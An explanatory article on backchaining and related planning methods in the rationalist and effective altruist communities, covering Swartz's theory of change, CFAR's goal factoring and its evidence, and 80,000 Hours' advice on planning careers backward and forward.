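# Backchaining in rationalist and effective altruist career and project planning

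## What backchaining is and how these communities came to use it

Backchaining is planning backward from a desired outcome. The planner asks what would have to happen just before the outcome, then what would have to happen just before that, and continues until they reach a step they can take now. Forward chaining starts from present actions, skills or opportunities and works towards the outcomes they could lead to. Most people do some of both without naming them, but two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, have made backchaining a deliberate exercise with workshops and worksheets.

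The rationalist community formed around a group of blogs, most importantly LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and decision-making that Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members study how human judgement goes wrong and try to get better at believing true things and getting what they want. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible, then give money or choose careers accordingly. Much of their written discussion takes place on the EA Forum.

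Two nonprofits matter most for planning. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012, according to its *Mission* page. It ran about 60 four-and-a-half-day workshops up to early 2020. It then declared what its *About* page calls "narrative bankruptcy", and began inviting people to new workshops in 2025. The other nonprofit, 80,000 Hours, gives free advice on careers with a large social impact. It is named after the number of hours in a working life (40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours). By its own account, two people about to leave Oxford founded it in 2011 because existing career advice did not address which paths did the most good. 80,000 Hours (2026) considers itself part of the EA ecosystem, but aims to act on its own views and reach a much wider audience. It now concentrates on risks from advanced AI.

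### The basic move

In February 2018 Davis Kingsley posted a short piece on LessWrong, listed in the site's *Planning & Decision-Making* index as "'Backchaining' in Strategy". Kingsley had recently heard several people in the community use the word and explained it with an example from office work. Someone wants colleagues to support a project. To persuade them, the team will have to give a presentation, which requires a slide deck, which in turn requires the relevant metrics. So today's task is to get the metrics.

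The planner here works out the steps in the reverse of the order in which they will be done. A forward planner who was good at making slides might have started on them before having anything to put in them. Each link in the example rests on a claim that the earlier step is necessary. The first such claim is doubtful, because a one-page memo or a private word with two managers might win the same support without slides. A fuller backchain would include these alternatives as branches. Kingsley thought the method was sound for concrete projects like this one but risky for distant aims.

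A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something a person wants because it serves another goal. *Theory of Change (i.e. back Chaining and reverse planning)*, an unsigned planning worksheet, describes a terminal goal as the "why do I care" reason for an action, such as wanting humans to have good mental health or wanting animals not to suffer on factory farms. In Kingsley's errand, the metrics, the slides, the presentation and the colleagues' support are all instrumental. A backchain can start from an instrumental goal, and short ones usually do, but then each step may lead to the next without the plan serving anything the planner cares about.

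### Older relatives, and one false twin

Programmers and mathematicians used the same method long before people on the forums did. In automated planning, a branch of AI, the textbook section *Regression Planning* describes a program that starts by picking an action that would achieve part of its goal. Whatever must be true just before that action becomes the new subgoal, and the program repeats the process until it reaches a subgoal that is already true. George Pólya recommended working backwards to students of mathematics in *How to Solve It* (1945).

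Backward induction, from game theory, also seems related to backchaining, and Kingsley saw little or no difference between the two. A reader replied that they are different procedures. Backward induction starts from every way a game can end. At each position one move before an end, the solver marks the best move for whoever has the turn, then does the same for positions two moves before the end, and so on back to the opening, until every position has a best move.

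For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. A player facing one or two coins can win immediately by taking them all. A player facing three loses against a competent opponent, since either move leaves one or two. A player facing four should take one, and a player facing five should take two, because both moves leave the opponent with three. Continuing to larger piles in the same way, the solver finds that if both players play well, the player to move loses when the number of coins is a multiple of three and wins otherwise.

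A backchainer starts from one desired outcome and considers only steps that lead to it. People can therefore use backchaining to plan a career or a political campaign, where nobody could list all the possible outcomes, let alone rank them. But it is weaker than backward induction, because it doesn't show that the first step is better than the alternatives or that other people will do what the plan requires. Backward induction shows which first step is best, and it also shows what other people will do, assuming each of them does what is best for themselves.

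### Swartz's theory of change

The worksheet opens by referring readers to *Theory of Change*, an essay that the programmer and blogger Aaron Swartz published on 14 March 2010. Swartz attributed the difference between effective and ineffective people to their skill at developing a theory of change. He had first heard the phrase among nonprofits and thought the idea applied to nearly everything.

Swartz's example is a person who wants a smaller defence budget. People typically start from what they already know how to do, so a blogger writes a blog post about the budget, a professional writer produces a book and an academic publishes papers. Swartz calls this a "theory of action", which is another name for forward chaining. With a theory of change, the person starts from the smaller budget and asks how, concretely, to achieve it, then asks the same question about each answer.

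Swartz puts the question to an audience and presses them on each answer. The budget shrinks when Congress passes a new one that authorises less for defence, which requires majorities in the House and the Senate and the president's signature. So the planner has to know what motivates politicians. Swartz names their sense of what is right, their wish for re-election, and psychological forces such as peer pressure. The chain branches here, since the planner can appeal to a politician's sense of what is right through persuasion, or to the wish for re-election by organising voters in the politician's district to demand the cut. Swartz leaves the audience to work out what to do with peer pressure.

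He follows the persuasion branch. Politicians' beliefs are hard to change, so the argument has to show that a cut would advance beliefs they already hold. Even with a good argument, a stranger who explained the case to Nancy Pelosi in a hallway would get only a smile and a nod, because she has no reason to trust someone she has never met. The planner therefore needs to find the people politicians trust and work out how to persuade those people. Willing politicians also need a measure to vote on, which someone must write and get introduced. They may still balk at the particular bill even if they agree with the general idea.

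Swartz breaks off there, remarking that it could take a while to get to a concrete action. Oddly for such an influential demonstration, it never reaches anything the reader could do. His second example also stops before reaching an action. He had told someone at a party that he was writing a book and wanted it to be a bestseller, and the person laughed. Swartz reasoned that a bestseller is a book that many people buy, and that people buy what they believe they want. He concluded that the book must meet some need, such as entertainment, escape or self-improvement, and reach readers through the media, early popularity or word of mouth. He does not report how the book sold.

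A commenter, Seth Finkelstein, compared wanting a bestseller to wanting to win the lottery, since far more people want one than can have one. He objected that Swartz had ignored the possibility of working all the way back only to find that nobody knows how to do the thing, or that trying is very risky. Another reader, Berthold Barth, replied that a lottery player chooses only how many tickets to buy, whereas a writer makes choices at every stage that can improve the odds. Barth is right about the odds, but this does not answer the objection, because backchaining cannot guarantee a feasible first step. *Regression Planning* describes the same problem in software, where a planner may pursue a subgoal that no sequence of actions can achieve. Finding this out is useful to a human planner if it happens on paper, before years of work.

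Swartz's complaint was with Washington organisations that spend millions of dollars a year and have hardly begun to consider this kind of planning. He did not think every blog post needed it. In a separate post, *A Theory of Change*, he observes that most campaign groups have a couple of steps at the beginning, such as writing to a member of Congress, and a couple at the end, such as cutting carbon emissions, but seem to expect a miracle in between.

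Among nonprofits, "theory of change" usually means an explicit, step-by-step account of how actions are meant to produce a final outcome. Backchaining is one way to develop such an account. *Nailing the basics*, a guide on the EA Forum, compares a theory of change to a building's blueprint and warns against common mistakes such as stopping at more immunisations when the real aim is better health, skipping intermediate steps, or never revising the theory once it is written.

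When Swartz's contrast between a theory of change and a theory of action reached LessWrong, readers disagreed about whether a theory of change requires backchaining. *Why a theory of change is better than a theory of action* criticizes people who want to improve the world but consider only the life paths they already see as "things I might do", and choose whichever looks most like helping. One reader said that the mainstream name for the remedy was backward planning. Another replied that the papers behind WikiLeaks contain a theory of change with no sequence of steps, only a belief that one particular mechanism works as a lever on the world. Swartz himself had helped develop RSS, a format for following updates from websites, and much of what came of it was impossible to foresee. The second reader has the stronger argument, because a person can have good grounds for thinking that a tool or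 an institution will matter without being able to say through which steps, and a strict backchain would ignore those grounds.

### Salamon on why people do not plan

The worksheet's other recommended reading, *Humans are not automatically strategic* (Salamon, 2010), addresses an earlier problem, that people with goals mostly do not plan for them at all. Salamon was answering a LessWrong post about why clever people waste effort. Its example was an imaginary comedian who wants to be the best ever and prepares by watching reruns of *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon compared such people to an eight-year-old sitting a calculus test. The child would fail even without a hidden fear of success, because most possible answers are wrong and nothing steers the child to the right ones. Most courses of action are likewise very ineffective, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards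 the few that work.

People do have goals in a limited sense, on her account. They tell stories about what they are aiming for, they look for activities that suit the part, and they sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. *Humans are not automatically strategic* then lists eight things that they do not do without prompting:

- ask what they are trying to achieve;
- ask how they could tell whether they had achieved it, and how to track progress;
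- become curious about information that would help;
- gather that information, for instance by finding out how others reached similar goals;
- test many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and record which work;
- put most of their remaining effort into the methods that work best;
- check that the goal is one they really want, free of unresolved fears and doubts;
- arrange their surroundings and company so that motivation survives frustration.

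Her everyday examples are hard to dispute. People enter long training programmes "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type all day never try a typing tutor. Her explanation is more speculative. She argued that the part of the mind that reasons in words is much better at abstract thought than the systems that drive behaviour, so a person can know the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still not want to step on it. She guessed that perhaps 5% of the population could see why these habits are useful once someone pointed them out, but gave no source for the figure.

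Salamon's eight items include two things a backchain needs at its end, a goal that the planner has examined and a way to recognise success. They do not include backchaining, and Swartz contributed the question of what must come just before the goal. One item is in tension with his approach, because Salamon wanted people to try many methods and see which worked, and nobody can do that by reasoning backward alone.

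One early commenter was exasperated that LessWrong's readers would rather debate their biases than correct them through dull trial and error. Two years later, CFAR, which Salamon co-founded, began trying to teach such habits. The essay still circulates. In May 2026, *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition* applied it to people trying to improve their emotional lives. Admirers commenting on *LW4EA humans are not automatically strategic*, a repost for effective altruists, write that they return to the essay from time to time but find the strategies hard to keep in mind and have yet to make them habits.

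More recent posts apply backchaining to work already under way. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, written by someone who works on AI safety, asks readers for at least one concrete scenario in which their daily work leads to the outcome they want, preferably built by backchaining. One of its sample chains resembles Swartz's, but with the last steps filled in. In that chain, preventing the construction of dangerous superintelligent AI requires international coordination, which requires politicians' support. Politicians listen to the public, and members of the public warm to arguments they hear often. Friends and family are part of the public, so the chain ends with talking to them about the risk.

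That can be done this evening, and the author accepts every link in the chain. But the chain shows only that the conversation could help. Contacting a political representative or finding a larger audience online might help more, and the chain wouldn't show that. The worksheet refers readers to goal factoring, a CFAR technique, for working out whether another activity would serve the same goals better.

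## How to backchain a project, and how CFAR teaches goal factoring

Swartz never worked either of his examples back to a first action. In the worksheet that recommends his essay, the planner finds one by asking what each step needs until they can answer yes to "Can I do that step tomorrow?"

### The worksheet

Plans of this kind branch, so the worksheet's author suggests drawing them as a tree, on a big piece of paper or in mind-mapping software. The planner then:

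1. picks between one and four terminal goals;
2. names the very last step that would bring each goal about;
3. asks what they would need to do or have in place for that step to happen;
4. asks the same about each answer, until every branch ends in something they could do tomorrow;
5. goes back through the activities, asks whether the next step could happen without each one, and considers cutting any that it could do without.

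A planner who meets an obstacle asks how to remove it and how to reach the goal without removing it. Steps can include learning something or trying something out.

Suppose someone wants older people on their housing estate not to be lonely. The last step is for these people to regularly spend time in company they enjoy, and a weekly lunch might achieve that. The lunch needs a room, food, guests and a way for the guests to get there. The library has a free room, but no bus runs from the estate at midday. The organiser could recruit drivers, or hold the lunch in the common room of the sheltered housing block where most of the guests live, which needs only the warden's permission. They can phone the warden tomorrow and ask two older neighbours whether they would come. Their first draft of the plan also included registering a charity, applying for a grant and building a website, but they cut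 these because the lunch can happen without them.

The cutting step removes unnecessary activities, but it does not check that the remaining ones are enough. The organiser needs the warden's permission, but having it will not make lonely people turn up. The worksheet addresses this in a companion exercise for people who are already busy. They list their goals for the next month, such as writing papers or putting on a conference, and add any task that takes more than ten hours a week. For each item they ask why it is good and what it accomplishes, repeating the questions until they reach a terminal goal. Then they backchain from that goal to see whether other actions would serve it better. Finally, they ask whether doing each step would make the next one very likely. Here the lunch organiser would have to reconsider how to invite guests, since a poster in the lobby probably won't draw people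 who have stopped going out, but a neighbour knocking on their door might.

The companion exercise in the worksheet is titled "Forward Chaining". It is a narrow version of forward chaining, because the planner mostly traces what an activity is already for and does not look for what else it could lead to.

The worksheet's rule can also wrongly reject an activity that serves several goals. The planner keeps a goal only if they would still want to do the activity for that goal alone. Someone might mentor students to help them, to keep up with the field and for the company. Together these reasons may justify ten hours a week, even if none does by itself. Under the rule, they would drop all three goals, and the mentoring would look pointless.

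### Who wrote it, and a real first attempt

The worksheet's author thanks Malcolm Ocean, whose instructions they adapted. Ocean created Intend (formerly Complice), an app that helps people plan each day around their long-term aims. The worksheet's author is probably Lynette Bye, a productivity coach who works with effective altruists. Bye's *Theory of change as a hypothesis* (2020) links to a template spreadsheet with the same "tomorrow" test and the same two questions about obstacles, almost word for word, although two people could have adapted Ocean's wording independently.

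Bye described the method under her own name in *Clearer paths and sharper ideas*, a podcast episode in which Greenberg (2021) interviewed her. She said that the chain will often be tenuous when the goal is big and far off, and that its quality depends on how well the planner knows the field. Greenberg's example was someone who wants to become a doctor and so needs medical school, and before that a pre-medical course. Bye pointed out that a planner who knew how much letters of recommendation matter would also do research with a professor during the course to get a good letter. A newcomer would not think of that step, so she expects a beginner's first steps to be mostly learning.

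The spreadsheet includes a first attempt by someone Bye had worked with, and it fits that expectation. The person wanted the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, to go well for the world. Their last step was to become either a respected technical expert with influence over AGI or an expert on AGI strategy who advises governments and philanthropists. They then listed what they would need, including a good way to choose between the two, a test of personal fit, excellent credentials and a strong network. Every action for the next day was reading, searching or talking to people. One was to talk to people who are good at building networks, followed by the note "who???", and another was to ask five people with well-developed views of their own how they had formed them.

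These are sensible things to do, but the chain is missing its last step. Each alternative would put the person in a position to help AGI go well, and the form leaves out what they would do once there. Without knowing that, the person cannot tell whether publishing in prestigious journals, which fills much of the form, is worth the years it would take.

Bye treats the chain as a hypothesis whose main use is to show which information is worth gathering. Her example is a first-year student who cares about climate change and sketches two routes, one from a job as a congressional staffer to writing climate policy, the other from working at a solar company to founding a cheaper one. Bye concedes that neither plan will work as written, but the student now has reason to take a policy class, shadow a staffer and apply for an internship at a solar firm, and the results will improve the plan. In *New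 Year Review Resources*, a list of planning aids, a coach regrets not having stressed enough how much revision a theory of change needs, and advises making commitments in proportion to certainty. The coach suggests starting with tests that often take about a week, and committing for a year or more only after several longer tests have gone well.

### Goal factoring

Goal factoring is a way of examining a job, habit or half-finished project that a person already has. The CFAR handbook chapter *Goal Factoring* introduces the idea with two shoppers who both want the last orange at the market. The farmer asks what they want it for. One needs only the peel, for mulled wine, and the other wants to eat the flesh, so both can get everything they want.

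The procedure has five steps. First, the person chooses an action, preferably one that they do often, that takes a lot of time, effort or money, or that they can't quite explain. Then they prepare to accept any result, whether that is giving up the action or carrying on as before. This is easier if they remember that they don't have to adopt any conclusion that feels wrong.

Next they factor the action into a list of the goals it serves, including social standing and self-image. Wanting to be something and wanting to appear to be it are separate goals. They check the list with the button test, imagining a button that would deliver every listed benefit without the action and asking whether they would press it and drop the action. If they hesitate, the action probably serves a goal they have not listed.

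In the fourth step they brainstorm other ways to meet each goal separately, then combine the ideas into a plan. The last step is a reality check, in which they picture living with the new plan and look for unmet goals. They then run Murphyjitsu, which means imagining that the plan has failed, finding the most likely cause and revising the plan to prevent it. The handbook's questions at this point are mostly about motivation, such as whether the person really expects to follow the plan and which parts feel unpleasant or like a duty.

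The technique can end at any of these steps. Another *Goal Factoring*, day 18 of a thirty-day LessWrong course called Hammertime, describes how its author discovered that their video game addiction was mainly an attempt to prove to their parents that a person could succeed without giving up games. After writing that down, the author could no longer endorse the habit. Goal factoring can also show that an action is worth keeping. A LessWrong reader who factored five-a-side football into exercise, fun and company concluded that it was a terrible way to get any of them, yet still felt uneasy about quitting. The reader then realised that they also played for low-stakes competition, the pleasure of playing as a team and some vanity about improving, and decided to continue.

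The name "goal factoring" confuses people because what gets factored is an action. One reader of the Hammertime version wanted to call it "action factoring", a name that Duncan Sabien, the handbook's main author, had long rejected. Another asked whether it meant factoring *into* goals, as prime factorisation breaks a number into primes.

### Valentine Smith's grading

The handbook's main example comes from CFAR's early days, when co-founder Valentine Smith was teaching, writing dissertations, running rationality seminars, commuting between two cities and trying to keep up a long-term relationship. He had begun to feel that grading was a waste of time, so he asked what it was for and listed five goals: giving students feedback, measuring how well he taught, showing that he cared, showing that he was competent, and motivating the students.

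When he imagined the button, he hesitated. After more thought he added two more factors to his diagram, and a second button test turned up nothing else. (The chapter then refers to six goals, although five and two make seven.)

Smith listed alternatives without requiring them to be good, practical or even sane. He could pay someone else to grade and poll the students separately about his teaching. He could use multiple-choice tests, give everyone the same grade, base grades on attendance, let students grade themselves or one another, or make the course so hard that half the class quit. He could assign grades at random and see whether handling the complaints took less time. None of the ideas was perfect, but going through them made him notice that ordinary grading also left him and the students waiting too long to find out how they were doing.

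The system he settled on dealt with this too. Students worked on the first problem of a test in black pen for about ten minutes. Then they switched to a red pen, Smith projected the solution, and they corrected and graded their own work before starting the next problem. According to the chapter, after a few rounds of fixes the system met all his goals and greatly reduced the three main drawbacks of grading.

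The example demonstrates the method well, because self-grading appears on the list among several absurd ideas and Smith might never have considered it if he had only been choosing between grading and not grading. But it is weak evidence, because CFAR is describing its own co-founder's success and the chapter doesn't include test scores, student comments or what happened when students graded themselves generously.

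### How it differs from backchaining

In goal factoring, a person starts with an action instead of an outcome, identifies the goals it serves, and then looks for possible replacements. It therefore suits an existing commitment, while backchaining is more useful for an aim that has no plan yet. The worksheet's companion exercise is close to goal factoring because it also begins with what the person is already doing.

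The methods also treat side benefits differently. A backchain keeps an activity only if it makes the next step possible. If the lunch organiser planned to cook, the cutting step would remove the cooking, because the guests could meet over shop-bought sandwiches. But perhaps cooking is the part the organiser enjoys, and without it they would lose interest by the third week. The button test in goal factoring would probably reveal this.

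However, goal factoring has no step that requires people to ask whether their goals serve a further purpose. Smith wanted to show his students that he was competent, and he looked for easier ways to do so. If he had backchained from whatever he cared about most, he might have found that he should not have been teaching that course at all.

### Who invented it, and whether CFAR still teaches it

People who were involved disagree about where goal factoring came from. One account is that Geoff Anders, founder of the nonprofit Leverage Research, and Andrew Critch of CFAR invented it independently and even used the same diagramming software. Another person had always understood that Anders developed it at Leverage and brought it to CFAR as a guest instructor. Salamon recalls that CFAR had it before she met Anders. She remembers teaching it in a class called "Microeconomics 1: Use Fungibility",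 with Anders among the students. Participants took an action they felt conflicted about, such as often eating lunch out, listed everything good and bad about it, and looked for a set of actions with all the good and none of the bad.

A more detailed chronology supports part of her account. Salamon and Smith taught the material at the first CFAR workshop in May 2012, under the title "Microeconomics 1: How to have goals". Anders attended the third workshop and taught at the fourth that November, when "Goal Factoring" first appeared as a class name. So CFAR was teaching the technique before Anders taught it there. But someone else remembers learning it from Anders in 2011, and nobody in these exchanges knew whether the two groups had shared ideas by then. Critch has a clearer claim to a related technique, aversion factoring, which deals with a person's reasons for avoiding an action. The Hammertime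 version combines the two by listing aversions alongside goals.

CFAR still teaches goal factoring. It included the technique in a June 2025 mini-workshop, where one of the two instructors was Davis Kingsley, who wrote the LessWrong post on backchaining. *More details on CFAR's new workshops*, published at the end of 2025, lists goal factoring among the classic classes that remain in the main workshop. CFAR also named it in the announcement of its workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026. Neither the handbook's contents nor the 2025 list includes backchaining as a separate class.

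### What CFAR knows about whether it works

CFAR gives each class an "epistemic status", a label for its confidence in the material, and labels goal factoring "Anecdotally strong". Sabien (2021) explains in *Participant Handbook* that classes with this label generally have little or no formal research behind them, and that instructors have refined them through practice and participants' feedback. The handbook has two stronger labels, "Firm" and "Established and confirmed". The chapter describes goal factoring as a straightforward use of reductionism that does not derive from any particular body of psychological research. CFAR wrote the handbook to remind participants of what they had practised at a workshop, and guesses that for people who only read about the technique, "most of the time, not all that much happens".

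A small study that Greenberg described in the podcast with Bye gives a little support to the brainstorming step. People wrote down a big life decision and their options. The researchers suggested that some of them add more options, and required the others to add at least one. About 20% of those required to add an option said at the end that they expected to choose it. This is a reason to look for one more option before deciding, even for someone who hasn't factored any goals.

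CFAR's most informative study followed people who attended its workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Keys reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that 196 people filled in a survey shortly before their workshop, and 135 of them (69%) filled in another about a year later. The study had no control group. The largest improvement was in how people approached projects, measured by whether they planned specific tasks, anticipated obstacles, found out how others had done something similar, and finished. The average score rose by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the original group to about the 67th percentile. Participants also reported being more satisfied with work (0.36), feeling less stuck in their lives (0.31) and being more conscientious (0.24). Their incomes, working hours and number of conversations about strategies for being more effective did not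 change significantly.

The project result is among those Keys trusts less, because the workshops teach that anticipating obstacles is good, and participants may have learned to give the better answer without changing what they did. He is less worried about missing responses. If everyone who skipped the second survey had stayed the same, the effects would shrink to 69% of their reported size, and the project result would be about 0.31. Keys thinks that assumption is too pessimistic. When he followed up with the two most recent groups until 88% had replied, their average improvement across the measures that had changed matched that of the whole sample.

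Keys compared the results with normal ageing to see whether people would have improved anyway. Conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at this age, far less than the participants' gain. Ordinary maturing is therefore an unlikely explanation, but some participants may have signed up when they felt stuck and would have recovered without help. His main evidence on this was a poll of CFAR staff, who thought on average that participants arrived at a slightly better time than usual. A randomised trial would have been more convincing. CFAR ran one in 2012 but considered it too small to be informative. It did not write up the results promptly, which it later called a mistake.

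Even a perfect trial of the workshop would not show whether goal factoring works. In *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a LessWrong discussion, Keys explained that CFAR's measures cover the whole workshop, not the effect of any single class. A 2016 survey of alumni did not separate the classes either. Staff judged that 18% of the workshop participants who replied had moved to a substantially better, high-impact path with significant help from CFAR. A participant's improvement might have come from goal factoring, another class, or a friend they made at the workshop.

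## How 80,000 Hours plans a career backward and forward

A career may last forty years, so if someone planned all of it backward from a final goal, most of the steps would be guesses. 80,000 Hours therefore keeps the long-term goal broad and plans only the next job or course in detail. The reader works backward from the long-term goal and forward from the openings they already have, then chooses among the options they find.

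80,000 Hours' *Career planning series* gives the fullest instructions, in a set of articles with a workbook that takes a couple of hours a week. *How to make your career plan*, a chapter of the organization's 2026 guide, covers much of the same material more briefly.

### Choosing a problem and a role

The reader starts by listing two to five global problems to work on. 80,000 Hours' *Summary* of the guide recommends problems that are large, solvable and neglected, and puts the risks from advanced AI first. The reader then asks what each problem most needs and what kind of work would supply it. 80,000 Hours' *How to generate ideas for longer-term paths* uses AI safety as an example. If the field most needs good research, the reader could become a researcher, help a research organisation run better, or join an AI company and encourage a culture of safety there.

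The result is a "longer-term path", which pairs a role with a problem, such as specialising in nuclear policy, or working in healthcare and donating much of the income. A path should be narrow enough to give direction but broad enough to survive a change of circumstances, so 80,000 Hours advises against tying it to one post. Readers can also find paths by starting from what they are good at, as people usually do. 80,000 Hours considers this approach a bit overrated, because some of the world's needs are far more pressing than others.

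### Finding next steps from both ends

Working backward, the reader asks what would get them into the role fastest. Much of the answer is career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials and other resources that put a person in a better position to have impact later. 80,000 Hours' *How to figure out your next career step* suggests that readers:

- work out which career capital would help most in the role;
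- study people who succeeded in it, especially those who advanced quickly or had an unusual background;
- look for a test that could rule the path out, such as applying to graduate school to see whether a research career is realistic;
- imagine being well on the way within two years, and ask what that would take.

The 2026 chapter adds a question for people already in the field: how could someone with the reader's background get into the role in five years? The test in the third prompt is unusual in a backchain because it may show that the reader should abandon the goal.

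Working forward, the reader looks for good opportunities without first asking where they lead. They ask friends, colleagues and people they admire about openings, and apply for lots of jobs. They also look for "open doors" that may soon close, places where they would learn quickly, and anything they are doing now that is going better than expected.

The backward prompts mostly produce ideas for qualifications, contacts and tests, while the forward ones produce particular vacancies. Vacancies matter because jobs vary so much within a field. Someone who thinks pandemics are more pressing than nuclear war might still do better in a nuclear policy job with an excellent mentor than in an ordinary job in pandemic policy. 80,000 Hours also often meets people who agonise over which path is best when applying for several jobs would have settled the question, because one offer would have stood out.

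A reader who is short of ideas can imagine that every current option is gone, combine two options, or change one to remove its main drawback. The next step is to rank the options by career capital, personal fit, immediate impact, supportive conditions and how much each would teach the reader about what to do later. The importance of each factor depends on the reader's career stage. The 2026 chapter describes three stages: exploring (most common at 18 to 24), building career capital (24 to 34) and using it (34 and over), though people who change fields may go back a stage. After ranking the options, the reader asks what information could most easily change the order. 80,000 Hours recommends removing options that credible people think might do significant harm, even if the reader disagrees.

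### An illustration

In an invented example, a 27-year-old hospital laboratory technician wants to help prevent pandemics and thinks she might do so by advising the government. Her vision is therefore a policy role in pandemic preparedness.

Working backward, she asks three advisers how they got their jobs. Two took a master's degree in public policy. The third ran a disease-monitoring project at a hospital and met officials through it. All three say advisers have to write clear briefings, so she writes one about how slowly her hospital reports unusual infections, partly to find out whether she enjoys the work.

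Working forward, she notices two openings. Her hospital needs someone to coordinate a one-year trial of testing wastewater for new viruses, and a diagnostics company has offered her a better-paid laboratory job. She scores the three options from 1 to 5 on each factor and counts exploration twice, because she doesn't yet know whether policy suits her.

| Option | Career capital | Personal fit | Impact now | Conditions | Exploration (doubled) | Total |
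|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Wastewater trial | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| Diagnostics company | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 18 |

The trial scores highest, but only if the coordinator deals with health officials. If the job is mostly posting samples, its career capital falls to 2 and its exploration score to 1 before doubling, which lowers the total to 15 and puts the trial last. She can settle this by asking her manager, which will tell her more than adjusting the scores. The manager confirms that the coordinator will brief the regional health authority every month, and she takes the job.

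### Why plan at all, and why not in detail

In 80,000 Hours' *How useful are longer-term career plans?*, the main argument for looking far ahead is that the highest-impact jobs usually need specialised career capital. People need knowledge of the problem, experience in the right area of policy or research, and contacts in a field that most people never come across, and they are unlikely to gain these by accident. Reaching the top of a field can also take years of work in one direction, and in some fields a detour is hard to reverse. A researcher who leaves academia, for example, may struggle to get back in. Someone who only wants a comfortable life has less need of a plan, since widely marketable skills will probably be enough.

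The argument against detailed plans is that too much will change. People's preferences shift more than they expect, the most pressing problems may be different in ten years, and people learn a lot about what suits them from their first job. Most of the high-impact people 80,000 Hours knows would not have predicted their current work ten years earlier. A person with a rigid plan may also stick to it when something better comes along.

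Both arguments can be right, because one supports choosing a direction and the other opposes fixing the route. But specialised career capital loses the most value when the direction changes. 80,000 Hours replies in *Planning to adapt* that skills often transfer much better than people think, and that people overestimate how much they would lose by switching. This is reassuring for a 21-year-old who regrets their degree, but less convincing for someone ten years into a speciality. The case for specialising early also gets weaker the better skills transfer.

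### Two horizons, three plans and a review date

80,000 Hours handles this uncertainty mainly by splitting the plan in two. The long-term options cover the next 5 to 25 years and include only problems and broad paths. The next step is specific and covers the next couple of years. A person can change their next step without changing their long-term options, and can revise those options without leaving their job.

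The second device is the ABZ plan, which 80,000 Hours adapted from a career book by Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn. Plan A is the preferred next step and the longer-term paths it could lead to, such as an economics PhD leading to research or policy advice. Plan B is a set of nearby alternatives, which the reader finds by asking why Plan A is most likely to fail. If no good PhD programme accepts them, for example, they might apply for policy jobs. Plan Z is a temporary fallback if everything goes wrong, such as living on savings or returning to an old job. If Plan Z would be intolerable, the reader should change Plan A, perhaps by first taking a job that lets them save more.

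The technician's Plan A is to run the trial and then apply for junior policy posts. Her Plan B is the master's degree, and her Plan Z is to go back to laboratory work.

The third device is a review, typically after 6 to 24 months or when important information is due. An academic might decide in advance to reconsider academia if they have not published a certain number of papers by a certain date. At the review, people ask what they have learned and whether it should change the plan. If they have more time, they can also ask what they would plan if starting afresh.

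The 2026 chapter illustrates these steps with the career of Megan Cansfield. While studying in Beijing, she decided she wanted to advise on international agreements about AI. Working backward, she looked at the usual ways into policy, such as fellowships and think-tank internships. Then, working forward, she considered what living in China made possible, and saw an advertisement for a job analysing Chinese social media for the US Embassy, which she got. By 2025 she had a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Her Plan B had been consulting on Asia or other public-sector work, and her Plan Z was to return to corporate investigations. 80,000 Hours chose a case that turned out well, and a China specialist in Beijing might have answered that advertisement without any long-term vision. Still, it is a good example of how working forward can turn up a way into a field that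 isn't among the usual ones.

### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours' early post *Introduction to our career model* concluded that rigid career plans "probably aren't that helpful" and might even do harm. It cited an experiment in which students proofread a paragraph containing errors of grammar and content. Those told to do their best were much more likely to notice both kinds than those told to look for grammatical errors. Proofreading is very different from choosing a career, but the experiment shows how a specific goal can make people miss other useful information. The post still advised readers to work backward. They should choose a long-term mission, map the routes to it by studying people who had done something similar, and use what the routes had in common to judge their next step.

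80,000 Hours later thought that some of its early material had overemphasized not worrying about long-term plans, leaving some readers with only a vague intention to build career capital of any kind. When it launched its longer planning process in 2020, one of the changes it listed was making clear that people should work both backward and forward. The planning series put working backward first because most people work forward by default.

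The current chapter tells readers to have a longer-term vision "but focus much more on your next step". The series had already told readers that it was often worth spending as much time on next steps as on longer-term plans, or even more. Both let very uncertain readers leave the long-term part blank. The time horizon has changed more, since a vision can now be something to reach in two to five years, especially for older readers or those with a "shorter time horizon".

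The chapter's reasons for focusing on the next step are the old ones, that plans change and that jobs vary widely within a path. It does not give AI as a reason, but 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI in 2025 partly because it thought people might plausibly develop AGI within several years. If that is right, a reader may not have a decade to build career capital.

### Ngo's case for career capital first

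In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety, advised most effective altruists to prioritise building career capital over doing good directly or working at EA organisations for at least the first few years of their careers. Ngo identified three assumptions behind this advice: influence depends on networks and credentials as well as skills; the most important skills transfer between jobs, so that leading one team prepares a person to lead most others; and people do far less good in their first few years than they can do later. Ngo guessed, with little confidence, that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, and that an experienced recruit might be worth over ten times as much as the same person fresh from university.

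Ngo's example is a senior executive at the World Bank, who could influence whole governments. It would be strange to tell a student to stake everything on becoming one, but after two years on that track the student would know much more about their chances, and could continue, try another field or bring their experience to an EA organisation. Ngo also thought that graduates felt social pressure to join EA organisations, because the people they went to for advice and enjoyed spending time with often worked there.

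Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours, replying to *The career and the community*, agreed that people should think about their impact over decades but wanted them to build more targeted career capital. Her example was Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, a Washington think tank that works on AI policy. Matheny's contacts were in intelligence, national security and technology policy. A career in management consulting would also have brought him prestige, but not the means to found CSET. She suggested asking which job would leave a person further along a priority path in five to ten years. In 80,000 Hours' experience, this is more often the narrower job.

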